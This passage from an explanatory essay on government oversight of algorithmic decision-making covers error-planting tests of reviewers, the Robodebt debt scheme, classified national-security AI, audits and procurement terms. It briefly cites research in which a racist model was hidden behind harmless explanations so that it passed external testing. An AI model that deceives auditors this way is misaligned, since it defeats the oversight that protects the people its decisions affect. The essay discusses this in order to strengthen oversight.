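Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to stop assuming that it works. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The agency would then have to let the public examine its justification and evidence, and get a democratic body to approve them, before adopting the system. M-25-21 goes part of the way by requiring agencies to test high-impact AI and train its operators, but it does not require them to show that the operators catch the AI's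 mistakes.

A department could get such evidence for trade-off analyses by planting errors. It could take 40 past analyses, put one serious mistake into each of 20, and see which ones its reviewers send back. If they returned 16 of the 20 faulty analyses and only 3 of the sound ones, the department would have good reason to rely on its reviewers. A test with five faulty analyses would provide little evidence, because reviewers who tossed a coin would catch at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for at least 16 of 20.

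A transport ministry that reviews dozens of studies a year could do this easily. A body that makes one plan every 20 years could not, but it could test its reviewers on smaller studies that use the same model. The public stage would suit the rarer decisions better, because they are important enough to interest people and slow enough to give them time.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm failed oversight can do. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. When tax records suggested someone had under-reported their income, an officer used to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2015 the government replaced most of that work with a calculation, and in 2016 it automated the process. The system took the income on file at the tax office, spread it evenly across the fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits the person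 would not have been due on those earnings. Anyone who disagreed had to find the evidence, sometimes from years before.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other half. She earned A$19,500 that year, an average of A$750 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rule), a calculation based on her average income would cut it by A$300 a fortnight. She would receive a bill for A$3,900 although she had reported everything correctly.

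At its peak the new system started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as officers had started in a year. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the law, but the government went ahead with the scheme without new legislation. From 2017 members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled repeatedly that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised the scheme's letters and website, but did not rule on whether the debts were lawful.

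The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

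In some ways Robodebt was the opposite of an opaque trade-off analysis. Anyone could have explained its formula in a sentence and checked it with a calculator. It also dealt with individuals, so each mistake affected someone who might still have the payslips to disprove it. A wrong assumption in a bus or river model could go unnoticed for longer, because the people it affects have no such evidence. Passengers who wait longer can't tell whether the model was wrong, the weather was bad or the council accepted the delay in return for cleaner air.

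The failure of oversight is also relevant to AI trade-off analyses. Lawyers, tribunal members and thousands of recipients found the error, but none of them could stop the scheme, and those who had the power to stop it continued it for years. A better explanation would not have helped much. The case also gives some support to human review, because the officers the system replaced could ask for payslips.

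Not all current rules would have covered Robodebt. M-25-21 probably would not count it as AI, because people wrote its only rule. Canada's directive probably would cover it. The Canadian guide exempts simple calculations, but Robodebt's calculation replaced an officer's judgement about whether a person owed money.

### When the analysis is secret

Robodebt's victims could at least go to journalists and the courts. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, examines what happens when people lack those options. Classification is the first black box, because it stops outsiders from seeing what national security agencies decide or why. An AI system that the agencies do not fully understand themselves is a second black box inside the first. Deeks worries that the usual checks on secret decisions, such as congressional committees,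 internal lawyers and inspectors general, will weaken if the officials they question cannot explain the system's advice.

The frameworks described here offer little help with national security uses of AI. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, the EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and Canada exempts national security systems while encouraging departments to comply as far as they can. Meanwhile, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 directive from President Trump pushes American security agencies to speed up their use of AI and work more closely with AI companies.

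Deeks would rely on people who are allowed to see classified information. She wants Congress to set a legal framework for the riskiest uses of AI, and the agencies' own lawyers and overseers to learn enough about AI to question it. Secrecy does not prevent most of the checks that matter for an analysis. A second team with security clearance can rerun a classified simulation, and an inspector general can plant errors in it. But the agency usually cannot publish the assumptions, and it is hard to find outsiders who have clearance, know the subject and are independent of the agency.

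### Who should be able to check

Governments have several ways to make checking possible. Staff who understand the models are the most useful, because they can question an analysis before anyone acts on it. They can vary the assumptions, run the fidelity tests and notice when a supplier's answer makes no sense. Without them, an agency has to take the supplier's word. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency within DHS, has said that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind Mobile Fortify, according to EconoTimes. But good technical staff are expensive, and they work for the people whose plans they may have to criticise. The American chief AI officers have this conflict too, because OMB expects them both to promote AI in their agencies and to oversee compliance, and lets them waive the safeguards.

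Audit offices are more independent and can demand documents that an agency would rather withhold. In 2022 the Dutch national audit office examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. But audits usually come after the decision, and they cover only the question the auditor asked. The US Government Accountability Office found in February 2026 that the DHS inventory of AI uses contained the required information, but that finding does not show whether the systems work well. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general was more revealing because it found 66 uses that DHS had left out of its public list without a formal justification.

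Private auditors can add capacity. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the British market for checking AI, though independent firms make up a relatively small part of it. *What is AI assurance*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports that such firms often cannot get access to the models and data. BCS also describes focus groups in which 35 members of the public cared as much about who did the checking as about what was checked, so an auditor paid by the supplier may not reassure them.

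Publishing the assumptions costs much less, and it lets opponents examine the analysis themselves. The Colorado River documents allowed conservation groups to argue from the government's own results. But the method only works if opponents have the time and skill to read hundreds of pages. A state government or an industry association can usually pay for that, but the ambulance callers in two valleys probably can't.

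All these people need access, which often depends on the purchase contract. If an agency cannot see a system's code or data, OMB lets it test the system by querying it directly or by sending the supplier test cases and getting back the results. Such testing is better than nothing, but the researchers who hid a racist model behind harmless explanations showed how a supplier could pass it.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the American government, has spent 2026 trying to improve its contract terms for AI. Its March draft required AI systems to support human oversight and traceability, with extensive documentation, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. After suppliers objected, a June version exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause,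 Seeks Feedback* (2026). That version still required suppliers to provide tools for recording how the system processes data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reports that the final language took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested.

Suppliers can fairly ask to protect their trade secrets, but a government can respect this and still have auditors inspect a model under a confidentiality agreement. For a trade-off analysis, the contract should also give the government the right to rerun the model with its own assumptions and to keep the exact version it used. A government with a small budget should probably begin with these terms and two or three people able to use them, because neither is much use without the other.

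Finally, one named official can answer for the result. Macpherson's review recommended a single responsible owner for every important government model, and M-25-21 requires a signature from whoever accepts the risk. Signing takes almost no effort and gives at least one person a strong reason to ask awkward questions. But it can also turn into the kind of empty review that Green describes, with the signer as a scapegoat. Many senior officials were involved in Robodebt, but those who knew of the legal doubts did not stop it.

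The official who signs therefore needs the power to stop the analysis or reverse the decision, and a duty to respond in writing to any warning from a lawyer, a tribunal or an analyst. In the ambulance region, that official would be the person who decides to close the valley stations at night. They would have to read the university team's findings about the model's errors and publish an answer to the valley doctor. They could also reopen a station the same week if waits turned out longer than forecast.
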